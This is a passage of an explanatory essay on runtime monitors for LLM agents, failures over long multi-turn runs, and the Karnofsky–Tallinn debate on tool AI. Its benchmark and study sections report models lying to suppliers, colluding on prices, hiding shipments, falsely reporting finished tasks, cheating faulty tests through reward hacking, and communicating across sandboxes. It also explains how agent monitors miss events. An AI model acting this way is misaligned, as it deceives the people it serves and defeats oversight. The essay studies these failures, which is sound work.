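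Under the formula, one approval also lets the assistant send any number of emails to anyone until it next reads a confidential file. If the employer meant for a person to approve each email, the rule has to require that.

If a person approves every step separately, the run satisfies the formula, because each email follows an approval. But this helps only if she connects the email with the file. If one colleague approves reading the salary list and another approves a friendly note to a supplier five minutes later, neither has reviewed the run as a whole.

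### Five small orders

A purchasing agent may spend up to $50 on an order and $200 in total.

| Order | Price | Total so far | Order within $50? | Total within $200? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 | $45 | yes | yes |
| 2 | $40 | $85 | yes | yes |
| 3 | $50 | $135 | yes | yes |
| 4 | $45 | $180 | yes | yes |
| 5 | $30 | $210 | yes | no |

The order that breaks the limit is the smallest of the five. Nothing about it is wrong except that four others came before it.

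The two limits are □(price ≤ 50) and □(total ≤ 200), but the second assumes that something keeps a total. Temporal logic over plain true-or-false statements can't add up numbers. The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that rules about quantities accumulated over a run need either a special encoding or a richer logic. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) have the monitor, the program that checks the run, keep counters for each session. If a counter starts at zero in each session, an agent that begins a new session every morning can spend $200 a day. A limit of $200 a month requires storing the total somewhere that outlasts the session.

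### One percent, a hundred times

In both examples the run goes wrong although every step does what it should. Steps also fail, and the chance that at least one of them fails grows with the length of the run. If each step fails with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is

```
1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63
```

If each step independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 10 steps, 50% after 69 and 99% after 500. To keep that chance to 1% over 100 steps, each step could fail only about once in 10,000 times.

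The calculation requires only that each step have a 1% chance of failing given that no earlier step has failed, which is slightly weaker than full independence. Real agents probably don't meet even this condition, and that chance can be higher or lower than 1%.

The true figure is lower than 63% if failures come in clusters. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scores agents on whether they follow a procedure, and it gives less weight to checks on exact values because one early arithmetic error could make many later checks fail. Suppose each first mistake causes nine more steps to fail. An average failure rate of 1% per step then means one such cluster in about 1,000 steps, so only about 10% of 100-step runs contain a failure. At the extreme, a model might misunderstand one request in 100 and get every step of it wrong, while making no mistakes on the rest. Its average failure rate is also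 1% per step, but only 1% of its runs contain a failure.

The figure is higher than 63% if the risk grows during the run, for example because the model builds on an unnoticed mistake or a customer keeps pressing after refusals. If the chance of a first failure rises steadily from 1% to 3% over the 100 steps, about 87% of runs contain a failure. Someone who measured only the opening steps would miss the increase.

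A failed step also needn't ruin the run. A coding agent that breaks a test can see the result, repair the code and still deliver working code, but an agent that emails the wrong person can't undo the mistake in the same way.

### When checking each step is enough

Checking each step is enough if the checked condition is an invariant of the whole state, meaning that it is true at the start and every step preserves it, like x = r + y·q in Hoare's division loop. Manna and Pnueli point out that the induction over the length of the run is part of the justification of this principle, so someone applying it has to establish only those two facts, however long the run is.

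For the purchasing agent, the invariant is that the total is at most $200. It is true at the start, when the total is $0. The check "is this order at most $50?" doesn't preserve it, because an order for $30 takes the total from $180 to $210. The harness can preserve it by allowing an order only if the price is at most $50 and the total plus the price is at most $200. It then refuses the fifth order, though the agent could still buy something for $20.

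The email rule needs only one remembered fact, which we can call "pending":

```
pending := no
when the assistant reads a confidential file:   pending := yes
when a person approves:                         pending := no
when the assistant asks to send email:          allow it only if pending = no
```

The invariant here is that no email has gone out while pending was "yes". It holds at the start because no email has gone out yet, and the last line preserves it.

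Neither proof assumes anything about the model, because the harness blocks disallowed orders and emails whatever the model requests. This is useful when nobody understands a model well enough to predict its requests. So a check that runs at every step can guarantee a property of the run, provided that it looks at enough of the state. Keeping the entire history is enough in principle for any safety property, though a number or a yes/no value will usually do.

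The word "whole" matters because steps taken by others can break an invariant too. If a second agent orders from the same account after the first agent's check but before its purchase, the total can pass $200, just as two overlapping handlers sold the bookshop's last copy twice. If the office assistant passes its summary to a second assistant whose own "pending" is "no", the second assistant can send the email. To prevent this, the harness would have to pass on the first assistant's "pending" value with the summary.

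### What a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out which requirements this kind of checking can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), he considers a monitor that watches a program's steps and terminates the program when its next step would violate a policy. One of his examples is a two-state machine that forbids sending messages after reading a file, which is the same as the office rule but without the approval.

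Such a monitor sees a single run and doesn't know what will happen next. It must therefore stop any partial run that would be unacceptable if it ended there, and it must stop every bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider proves that any requirement such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, one that forbids some bad event.

A monitor can't enforce liveness properties, which require some good event to happen eventually, because no partial run rules out the good event. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but the seller can still stop without serving anyone. Similarly, a harness can prevent a purchasing agent from paying an invoice twice but can't guarantee that the agent pays it once. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) accordingly treats unfulfilled obligations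 as a separate kind of failure.

A monitor that works by stopping the program also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, but the seconds keep passing after the program stops. If the limit is 60 steps of the program instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before anyone's wait exceeds it.

The employer presumably wants to keep confidential information from outsiders, but no such monitor can enforce exactly that. Whether an email reveals a secret depends partly on whether the assistant would have written something different if the secret had been different, and a monitor that observes only the actual run can't determine this. The office rule is a stricter substitute that the monitor can enforce, but it also blocks harmless emails, such as one about lunch.

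Harnesses usually return a refusal to the model instead of ending the run. According to Schneider, a monitor that can do this as well as halt the run can't enforce any more policies than one that can only halt it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that monitors that can also insert actions, or hold them back and release them later, can enforce some requirements that aren't safety properties. But they can't hold back an email while the program waits for the reply to it.

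### Writing the rules for language-model agents

Since 2025 several groups have built languages for stating such rules about agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Agent-C. In its formal model, each tool call adds an event to a trace. The event records the tool, its inputs, relevant facts from the tools' stored data just before the call, and the tool's output.

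A rule in their language can require that one call come before another, and can also relate the contents of the two. In one example, an agent for an online shop may look up an order only if it has already identified the customer by email address and that customer owns the order. Without the second condition, a customer who has proved her own identity could have the agent look up someone else's order.

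When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call and the model has to produce another. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace can satisfy the rules before Agent-C accepts a call, it can still do so afterwards.

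The language also has rules about later steps, such as "after opening a file, close it". These don't contradict Schneider's result, because Agent-C doesn't force the model to close the file. If the model tries to finish with the file open, the run ends with an error marker instead of a safe-completion marker. The guarantee covers only runs that end with the safe-completion marker.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They used 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, and gave each set 17 more tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. The table shows results without and with Agent-C for two 2025 models. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

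| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks: policy followed | Ordinary tasks: completed | Forbidden requests: harm done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% | 29% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% | 12% → 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% | 4% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% | 2% → 0% |

The theorem predicts the 100% figures, provided the rules express the policy correctly. The completion figures are more informative, because a system that refused everything would also follow the policy perfectly. Here the rules slightly raised the number of completed tasks. Part of the gain may come from runs that would otherwise have reached the customer's goal by breaking a rule. The harm figures rest on few cases, since 29% of 17 tasks is five. With Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights are public, an ordinary task took 480 seconds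 on average with Agent-C and 333 without any guardrail.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler form of rule, with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, it must ask the user. In the paper's own tests, these rules stopped every hazardous task given to a simulated household robot, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%. The rules also caught more than 90% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run.

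When Kamath and colleagues wrote the shop's policy in AgentSpec, Qwen3-32B followed it on 84% of ordinary tasks, compared with 38% with no rules and 100% with Agent-C. On the airline tasks, the completion rate was slightly higher with AgentSpec (39%) than with Agent-C (36%). The comparison depends partly on how well they wrote the AgentSpec rules, because AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary code that can examine the run so far. A developer can therefore enforce the order of steps in either language, but has to write code to track it in AgentSpec, whereas an Agent-C rule can state it directly.

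Other systems differ mainly in how they treat a rule that the agent hasn't yet satisfied. The one by Xiao and colleagues blocks a call only for a violation that nothing can repair, and counts an obligation as a failure if it is still open when the session ends. Elkoussy and Perez also wait until the end of the run to check rules about what must eventually happen. They compared two ways of enforcing the remaining rules on seven models. Blocking an offending call once, with a warning, improved compliance for five of them. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was worse than no enforcement or warnings for four of the seven, because a stopped agent can't recover.

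### What the harness can see

A rule can mention only events that the harness records. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how much this matters by replaying recorded agent runs through an existing temporal logic monitor. Each of their five general rules required earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. The rules flagged 72% of 483 recorded attacks in one collection. In a second collection, they flagged 70% of successful attacks but also 29% of ordinary runs.

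The false alarms came largely from missing information. The second collection's 6,899 runs contain no approvals, because the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so every payment in them breaks the rule "no payment without approval". In τ-bench, where the customer keeps replying, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. None of the three collections of attacks and unsafe behaviour that they audited recorded the time of each event, so the researchers could not test a rule such as "the user consented within the last 24 hours" on those runs.

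Better records allow more precise rules. For the banking tasks, a rule that flagged only payments to recipients who had never appeared in the account's earlier records replaced the rule about all payments. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of ordinary runs, but the share of successful attacks caught also fell, from 79% to 70%.

Even a recorded approval may not mean that the person approved. Kamath and colleagues gave their agents an extra tool that records the customer's confirmation. Since the model decides when to call the tool, the trace apparently shows only that the model reported a confirmation, and the customer may have said something less definite. The office rule would be safer if the person's own click set "pending" back to "no".

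Someone also has to define in advance which events count as, for example, a send or an approval. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" must cover them all. An assistant that can run commands on a computer may be able to send email without using its email tool, and a calendar invitation can carry a paragraph of text. Definitions can also be too broad. Kekatos and colleagues first recognised approvals by searching tool names for fragments such as "ack", which also matched tools for the messaging service Slack.

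Language models can help write the rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written policy into their rule language, and a small model working under those rules did exactly as well as under the handwritten ones. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for a self-driving car from a description of the system and its tools and three sample rules, with no examples of dangerous situations. These rules prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, whereas rules adapted from earlier work prevented them in all eight. The shop's policy already set out what the agent should avoid, but translating a policy can't be relied on to fill its gaps. For example, a purchasing agent that obeys both spending limits can still spend $200 on ink for a printer the office no longer owns.

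## What measurements show when one call becomes a long interaction

Most language model tests consist of one complete question and one graded reply. A chat or an agent run involves many calls, so a good score on single questions may not carry over. One reason is that a longer run has more chances to fail, even if its steps are independent. Another is that each reply feeds into later calls, so one mistake can change what happens next. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to keep the task the same and change only the interaction.

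### One instruction in five pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six kinds of task such as writing code and querying a database, and split each into pieces. One instruction is a school maths problem in which Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. (He gains 12 an hour, so it takes 5 hours.) In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, played the user. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

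For four of the tasks they also tried two ways of repeating the information. The table shows GPT-4o's scores.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| the original, in one message | 93% |
| all the pieces, as a list in one message | 91% |
| one piece per message | 59% |
| one piece per message, each message repeating the earlier pieces | 65% |
| one piece per message, then a last message repeating them all | 77% |

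Across all 15 models and six tasks, the models kept on average 95% of their original score when they received the pieces all at once, so the pieces contained nearly everything a model needed. They kept 61% when the pieces came one at a time, even though a conversation counted as a success as soon as any reply was right, which could give a model several attempts.

When an instruction was split across several messages, the models mostly became less consistent rather than less able. Their scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between a good run and a bad run of the same split instruction averaged 50 points. Removing the randomness from GPT-4o's replies cut the gap between runs to about 3 points for instructions given in one message, but only to about 30 for split ones. According to Laban and colleagues, a difference of one token early in a conversation can grow into larger differences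 later.

They also found that models tend to answer too early and then rely too much on what they wrote. A model that hasn't yet received the fact about melting might reply "3 hours" and base its later replies on that wrong answer. The last row of the table supports this explanation. The final message contains the same information as the list, but GPT-4o scored 77% instead of 91%, even counting conversations it had already solved before that message. The difference is the earlier conversation, which seems to have lowered the score. Laban and colleagues advise users to collect everything they have said into one message and start a new conversation, which discards the kind of persistent memory that helped Goldin's answering machine.

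Several turns alone aren't enough to cause the loss. Neither of the two models tested did worse at translating a German document when it arrived two sentences at a time than when it arrived whole. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

The simulated users spoke only English, asked only for work with a checkable answer and revealed at most one piece of information per message. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse, because real users wander and may never supply all the facts. That is plausible, but real users can also point out that an answer looks wrong, which might help the conversation recover.

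*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a mismatch between the user's intent and the model's interpretation of it, rather than to a lack of ability. It reports that a method aimed at this mismatch greatly reduces the loss for a range of models. This explanation fits the table, since GPT-4o could solve most of the problems when it had all the facts at once.

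It is unclear whether the models of late 2026 still lose this much, because the strongest models in the original test, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025. Better scores on single questions don't necessarily mean smaller losses, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as large a share of its score as Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model.

### A year of running a vending machine

Splitting an instruction makes a conversation of a few messages, while the company Andon Labs tests agents over thousands. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version of its test, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. The agent emails suppliers, restocks the machine and sets prices. Each call receives only the most recent 30,000 tokens of the history, though the agent can also save notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages,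 and each model had five runs.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. On average, every model stopped selling before its runs ended.

Backlund and Petersson traced most failures to the same small mistake. The agent tries to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, but the goods arrive later that day, so the attempt fails. A person would check again in the evening. Instead, one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent announced that it was closing the business, found that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent that had checked its stock only once, too early, emailed the supplier every day to demand a refund, shortening its deadline from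 30 days to one second.

A full context window doesn't explain these failures well. Many models kept selling for weeks after their 30,000-token windows had filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17, although nine averages are too few to support a firm conclusion.

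Length and feedback probably both contributed. Each delivery is a new chance to misread a date, so a longer run contains more misreadings even without feedback. But in the escalating emails, later steps seem to have built on a single mistake. The test doesn't measure how much each effect matters, because it has no comparison in which a fresh agent takes over the same machine on the same day without the earlier messages.

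The best models no longer stall, and in the second version of the test they tended to use their tools at a steady rate all year. This version covers a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, but it also provides better tools for notes and reminders. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranked GPT-6 Astra first in September 2026 with an average final bank balance of $15,515. That is far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

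Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three newer models, first with each running a vending machine alone and then with all three competing at the same location.

| Model | Alone (average of six runs) | With two rivals (average of four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

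Each model earned less with rivals, as expected when three machines share the same customers. Rivals also make collusion possible. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

Andon Labs reports that the main problem with these three models is deceit. For example, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model received, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. Such lies don't require a long interaction, since Opus 5.5 told another one on day 6. Grok 4.7, however, wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, so one bad decision could guide later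 steps. The bank balances show none of this, and *AutoVend*, a related test from October 2026, argues more generally that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

A model can also recognise that a long interaction is a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, says that Claude Fable 5.2 did so and came only 12th. The model recalled details from the original paper, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its result may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

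### Two weeks with memory and email

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents in a live setting instead of a simulation. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had persistent memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some requests were ordinary and others were deliberate attacks. The report describes eleven cases in which agents disclosed sensitive information, obeyed people who did not own them, carried out destructive commands, or passed unsafe practices on to other agents.

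It also lists uncontrolled resource consumption, which could come from a loop with no stopping condition or from a job that ends only after using far too much.

In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Someone who checked only the agent's final message, as in a test of single replies, would have marked these runs as successes.

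The researchers were looking for failures, so their eleven cases show what can happen but not how often. The study had no comparison group of agents without memory or without other people to talk to, so it can't show whether the failures came from the persistent surroundings or from giving a model powerful tools, which could do damage in a single step.

### One accepted cheat

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of shared surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies reward hacking, which means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. For example, if the task is to add two numbers and the test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, an agent could cheat by writing code that returns 5 for that one case. The instructions forbade this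 and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents working alone and agents working in teams cheated at different rates partly because their instructions differed. The team version said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A fairer comparison gives every agent a teammates' file and changes only the number of accepted cheats in it.

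| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large but not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop the next agent from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the file also cheated. The rejected code stayed in the file, where the next agent would read it and see how to pass the test.

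Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256 and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The study had 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, but about four-fifths of the agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in ordinary use.

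Testers also can't assume that agents they run separately stay separate. In an August 2026 investigation, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents in separate sandboxes had been communicating (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### What the history carries, and when it helps

Vaid also tested whether the effect carries over to a second problem, this time with an empty file. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. The two groups did equally long tasks, so length can't explain the gap. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. So the transcript carried most of the effect and the notes carried little, though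 notes like Grok 4.7's may carry more.

The effect also occurs without a loop. Vaid tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which each gave one reply with all the files pasted into the input. An accepted cheat made them more likely to cheat too. This fits the description of a model call as a function from an input text to a distribution over replies, since the loop changes only the inputs. A tester could have predicted the cheating from single calls by including a teammate's accepted cheat in the question, but would have had to think of it. In a long run, the agents write much of the later input, so it is hard to list the inputs that matter in advance. After a bad run, though, a developer with a saved transcript can turn the moment just before the mistake into a single-call test.

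The same feedback can improve results. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discovered that its vending machine sold more at weekends, which nobody had told it and the human participant didn't notice. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business a failure and spent over 800 messages doing nothing useful. It then saw from the date of an email that it had tried to restock before its goods arrived, so it restocked and made some sales. Failed tests help coding agents in a similar way, and a warning about a blocked call helped most of the models Elkoussy and Perez tested.

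Other agents can also give useful feedback. Vaid showed agents a record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, with no labels on the code. Of 80 agents, 61 cheated. When one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 12 of 80 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the file didn't show whether the check had accepted the cheat, and 82% did after the same warning when the file showed that it had.

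## Tool AI as a program that reports and stops

Many failures of long runs come from feeding a system's output back into its input, so one response is to build only systems that give a person an answer and then wait. Holden Karnofsky proposed roughly this in 2011. People had repeatedly asked his organization, GiveWell, to assess the Singularity Institute, which worked on how to make a future superhuman AI friendly to people. Karnofsky discussed the Institute with one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) contains their exchange, which began with a phone call on 10 May and continued by email until 24 June. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, also joined the call.

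### Two lines of code

In a phone call with Tallinn, Karnofsky argued that if people could build a computer that works out how the world would respond to different actions, they could have it report the results instead of acting on them. People in the field called such a system an oracle. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself might do harm, for example if the system turned the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check the answer.

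Karnofsky then compared prediction with arithmetic. Computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight without rewriting their own code, and he thought the same could happen with prediction once people understood how to turn data into predictions. On 13 May he wrote out the kind of program he meant:

```
prediction := prediction_function(data, hypothetical_action)
print prediction
```

The first line calculates what would happen if someone took a certain action. The second line shows the user the result, and the program ends. Karnofsky thought that if the function were as good as the method people use, but ran on better hardware with more data, this program would seem to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of intellectual work.

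Two days later he compared the program to Google Maps, which shows a route to the destination the user enters but doesn't drive the car. The user can change the route by insisting on a certain road.

### The Google Maps AGI

On 18 May Karnofsky sent a longer sketch of what he called the Google Maps AGI. In the notation used for Hoare's division program, it looks like this:

```
utility := construct_utility_function(user's request)
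best_score := minus infinity
for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome := prediction_function(action, data)
    score := utility(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score := score
        best_action := action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes the user would prefer. Karnofsky assumed that this step would understand what a speaker wants about as well as a person does. The second line, which his sketch leaves implicit, ensures that the first action tried becomes the best so far. The loop then goes through a fixed list of actions. For each one, it predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data, larger than any person could process, and scores it. If the score beats the best so far, the program stores the action. The last line displays the best action in a form like a route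 map, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and different assumptions.

Suppose the user asks for the fastest way to the airport, and the score is minus the number of minutes.

| Action tried | Predicted journey | Score | Leader afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 70 minutes | −70 | bus |
| train | 40 minutes | −40 | train |
| taxi | 55 minutes | −55 | train |

The program reports the train. Hoare's method is easy to apply to this loop. The invariant is that the leader has the highest score of the actions tried so far, and the number of untried actions shrinks with each pass. The program therefore stops and reports the best-scoring action, as long as the list is finite and every call to the prediction function returns.

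The proof does not establish that the prediction is right, or what the prediction function does while it runs. Karnofsky said the prediction function was the only one that needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and Tallinn said it was the one that worried him. In June Tallinn called it "a rug" under which all the potential problems had been swept. He had also asked what an oracle would do with a very hard question, such as whether a given program halts, and what would guarantee that its attempt to answer had no harmful side effects.

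Karnofsky answered that considering several courses of action requires estimating their consequences without carrying them out, and that people already do this safely in their heads. He pictured the prediction function as a complicated formula applied to an action and some data. That is a fair description of a function written to have no side effects, but it doesn't limit how much time or hardware the function may use, which is the concern in Tallinn's example of a planet turned into a computer. A step limit would resolve the question about halting, though the program would sometimes have to report that it had found no answer.

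### Calculate and summarise, or calculate and execute

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised the Institute for neglecting the distinction between a "tool" and an "agent", and described each as a pair of instructions.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First instruction | calculate which action would maximise a parameter P, given existing data D | the same |
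| Second instruction | summarise the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring actions | carry out the action |

Karnofsky claimed that programmers can separate the two instructions in "most/all modern software", and so choose the tool's second instruction over the agent's. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It spoke its answers on television, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores. He expected an AGI to allow the same choice, because intelligence seemed to him to involve scoring possible actions before taking any of them, though he was not highly confident of this.

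Separating calculation from action is easy when the whole calculation can finish before anyone acts. It takes more work when later calculations need the results of earlier actions. A coding agent could become a tool by displaying each edit instead of making it, but then a person would have to make every edit, run the tests and paste the results back.

Karnofsky also argued that a tool has no reason to deceive its user, since neither of its instructions is to maximise any outcome in the world. In the airport example, the loop compares the bus, the train and the taxi, but no line of the program compares ways of wording the report by how the user would react.

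### The argument in numbered premises

Karnofsky did not set out the following argument himself, but what he wrote supports each premise.

1. A tool's work ends when it displays a result to a person.
2. The tool's data stay fixed while it runs.
3. What happens next is a person's decision.
4. Therefore, a tool is a transformational system.

The programs end in "print" or "report", and the tool's second instruction is to summarise. Karnofsky wrote that a tool-AGI takes its existing data as fixed, but if more data would help, it can explain why and suggest how to collect them. A Google Maps user can follow the route, email it to a friend or ignore it.

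The conclusion depends only on the fixed data and the displayed result, not on the person's decision. If the data are fixed, nothing the program does can affect its later inputs during the run, and once it has displayed the result it has nothing more to do. A payroll program that sends its results straight to a bank's computer is transformational even if nobody looks at them. But the person's decision matters a great deal for safety, because it determines whether a bad answer has consequences.

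Karnofsky loosened the requirement that the data stay fixed. He said a tool might have a small set of safe actions for collecting data, such as requests to a Google service, and that people could give it more freedom as it proved reliable. A tool that sends a search, reads the results and chooses its next search based on them is reactive toward the search engine, although its user still gets a single report.

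He also answered the objection that an AGI would have to improve its own code and would become an agent by doing so. He replied that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of iterations, or at a set level of intelligence, and yield a new tool. Only the iteration limit makes this a bounded loop, because the process may never reach the set level of intelligence.

### Tallinn's "master" program

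Tallinn's main objection came on 13 May, before he had seen any of Karnofsky's code. He considered three kinds of oracle:

- An oracle that can't predict the effects of changing its own code and hardware isn't really more powerful than the people who made it.
- An oracle that can predict these effects better than its developers, and makes the changes, gains power, makes further changes, and so on. This is the runaway process that the Institute feared.
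- An oracle that could improve itself but doesn't is the case closest to Karnofsky's proposal. Tallinn thought it unstable, because someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, on purpose or through a bug.

His example was a master program that keeps asking the oracle which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. In code it might look like this:

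```
repeat forever:
    packets := oracle("Which packets would do most to remove the oxygen?")
    send packets
```

Each call to the oracle takes a question, returns an answer and ends, so the oracle is still transformational. The loop around it never ends, and what it sends affects the world that the next answer has to take into account. In his message of 15 May, Tallinn added that the master program could instead request improvements to the oracle's code and install them, which would turn the third case into the second.

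This is the structure of an agent loop, with the oracle in place of the language model and the master program in place of the harness. Tallinn described it more than a decade before people began building such loops around chat models.

Karnofsky first replied that connecting a car to Google Maps as a "master" is neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. On 25 May Tallinn asked whether he agreed that it would be rather trivial to add a main loop that used the predictor to maximise an explicit goal. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He was unsure what the loop could achieve, because a program that can only send packets might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. He still thought the arguments that such a program would find a way to overpower people were probably correct.

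He was more worried about the people who would own such a program. When he sent the two-line version, he called it enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. A greedy owner could ask it for superweapons and take over the world before anyone else had one. He thought such an owner would not want to let the AI loose, and would have it improve its predictions in a loop that ended by displaying a plan. So the disaster he feared most could happen without a master program, if a greedy owner used the report from a tool that reports and stops.

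Tallinn agreed that the program was unsafe because it could be misused, through malice or a bug, but he saw this as a reason for more safety research. He also argued that if several groups had such programs, competition would push each to reduce the time its program spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky accepted this but didn't think it mattered much, because he expected the first reckless owner to win outright.

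In one respect, Tallinn's view has held up better. In June Karnofsky wrote that people don't hook software up to an acting agent until they are very confident that it is safe. Today, about 100 lines of code are enough to turn a language model into a coding agent, and people run always-on agents on their own laptops with far less confidence. But nobody has tested the prediction about a single owner with superweapons, and Karnofsky's general point that a tool is as dangerous as its user doesn't depend on that prediction.

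At the end of the exchange, Tallinn put the probability of Karnofsky's whole scenario below 10%, and probably below 1% after weighing further evidence. The scenario required that the first AGI be of the Google Maps kind, that it have no side effects, and that nobody use it to create another kind. Karnofsky thought their disagreements were mostly about how people would behave and how to handle uncertainty, not about programming.

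The objection came up again in 2012, when a reader commented in the LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* that "tools can be used to build agents." Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute published a longer response, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. The essayist Gwern later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that there are strong incentives to turn tools into agents.

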